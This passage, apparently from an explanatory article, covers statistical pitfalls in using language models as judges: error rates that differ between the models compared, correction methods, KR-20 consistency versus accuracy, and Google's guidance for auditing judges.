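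A worse failure occurs when the judge's error rates differ between the models being compared. Suppose the judge with *A* = 0.92 and *D* = 0.68 was tested on model X, which is right 60% of the time. Model Y is right 55% of the time, but its mistakes are more convincing, so the judge catches only half of them. The judge scores X at 68% and Y at 73%. Correcting both scores with X's error rates gives 60% for X and 68.5% for Y, which widens the worse model's lead from 5 points to 8.5.

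Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. The table shows each judge's *J*:

| Subject | Judge | *J* on Gemma's answers | *J* on Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
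| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. One comparison that used the same error rates for both models ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence.

Fiedler recommends estimating *J* for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero. Even if it could, the error rates may still differ. For Mistral Large in maths, the 95% interval includes both zero and a difference of 0.25. Labelling some answers from every model is safer, though it removes much of the benefit of reusing labels. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ with separate labels for each model remained reliable where the shared correction failed.

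Even careful studies sometimes assume that a judge's error rates on one kind of input also hold for another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide which of 65,704 pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The model's detection and acceptance rates came from 164 labelled pairs, none of which compared two human reviewers. The paper applies these rates to human pairs and calls this "a plausible but untested assumption".

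### Other methods for imperfect judges

When expert labels are scarce, a developer can restrict the judge's estimated error rates to a range that those labels make plausible. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimating the error rates together with the model's failure rate. This lowered the mean squared error by up to 9%. Making separate estimates for answers on which the judge was more or less confident lowered it by up to 30%. Since these errors are squared, the typical error fell by at most about 5% and 16%, respectively.

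Another approach is to learn how the judges err on several models and apply the pattern to new ones. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a majority vote of the 14 judges was off by as much as 14.8 points on a model's score. Rejecting feedback when any four judges objected reduced the largest error to 2.8 points. A regression based on expert labels for five models reduced it to 1.2, but the labels took about 200 hours of work. Nearly 10% of the judges' replies were missing or malformed, and the majority vote was especially sensitive to them.

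### Consistency is not accuracy

Some teams try to avoid expert labels by measuring whether a judge's verdicts are consistent. One common statistic, KR-20, measures how far the items on a yes/no checklist rank the answers in the same way. With *K* items and an average correlation *r* between them, it is roughly

$$\text{KR-20}\approx\frac{Kr}{1+(K-1)r}$$

In the test of Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten-item science checklists, Zhu calculated a KR-20 of 0.522 from the judge's verdicts and 0.523 from the correct ones. A perfect judge would have scored almost the same, so the first number alone doesn't show that the judge caused the low reliability.

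KR-20 depends heavily on how much the answers differ in the number of items they meet. It is high when some answers meet nearly every item and others meet almost none, because the items then rank the answers alike. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, changing only how much the answers differed moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

Mistakes can even raise KR-20. Haiku's errors clustered in certain answers and questions, and if they had been scattered at random, KR-20 would have averaged 0.470. A judge that answers every item from a general impression could therefore look very consistent. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) found correlations above 0.93 between judges' scores on supposedly separate criteria.

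Zhu also criticizes *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) for treating a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model cannot judge, because reliability also depends on how much the answers vary. Zhu recommends reporting any reliability coefficient next to the same coefficient computed on the correct verdicts, along with the judge's two error rates for each checklist item. The error rates show which items need rewriting.

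High agreement between runs is not enough either, because it can hide faulty reasoning, as Shergadwala (2026) warns in *The Stability Trap*.

### Google's audit guidance

In October 2026, Google published a three-part method for auditing judges, which Lagonsin (2026) describes in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. The first part is to run the judge several times on the same output, since large swings in its results suggest that the rubric is ambiguous. This takes little effort, but it is only a first check.

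The second part compares the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement, such as Cohen's kappa. Suppose 90% of the test answers are correct and a judge has an acceptance rate of 96% and a detection rate of 25%. It agrees with the experts 89% of the time, but its kappa is only 0.25. The low kappa shows that the judge is weak, and the two rates show that the problem is missed errors.

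The third part uses a separate judge for each criterion, to prevent a halo effect, and at least two models for each output. Neither remedy worked reliably in the studies described earlier, so a developer should include this design in the test instead of adopting it by default. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, another Google guide, recommends pass/fail labels over numeric scores. Such labels make it easier to count false alarms and missed errors.
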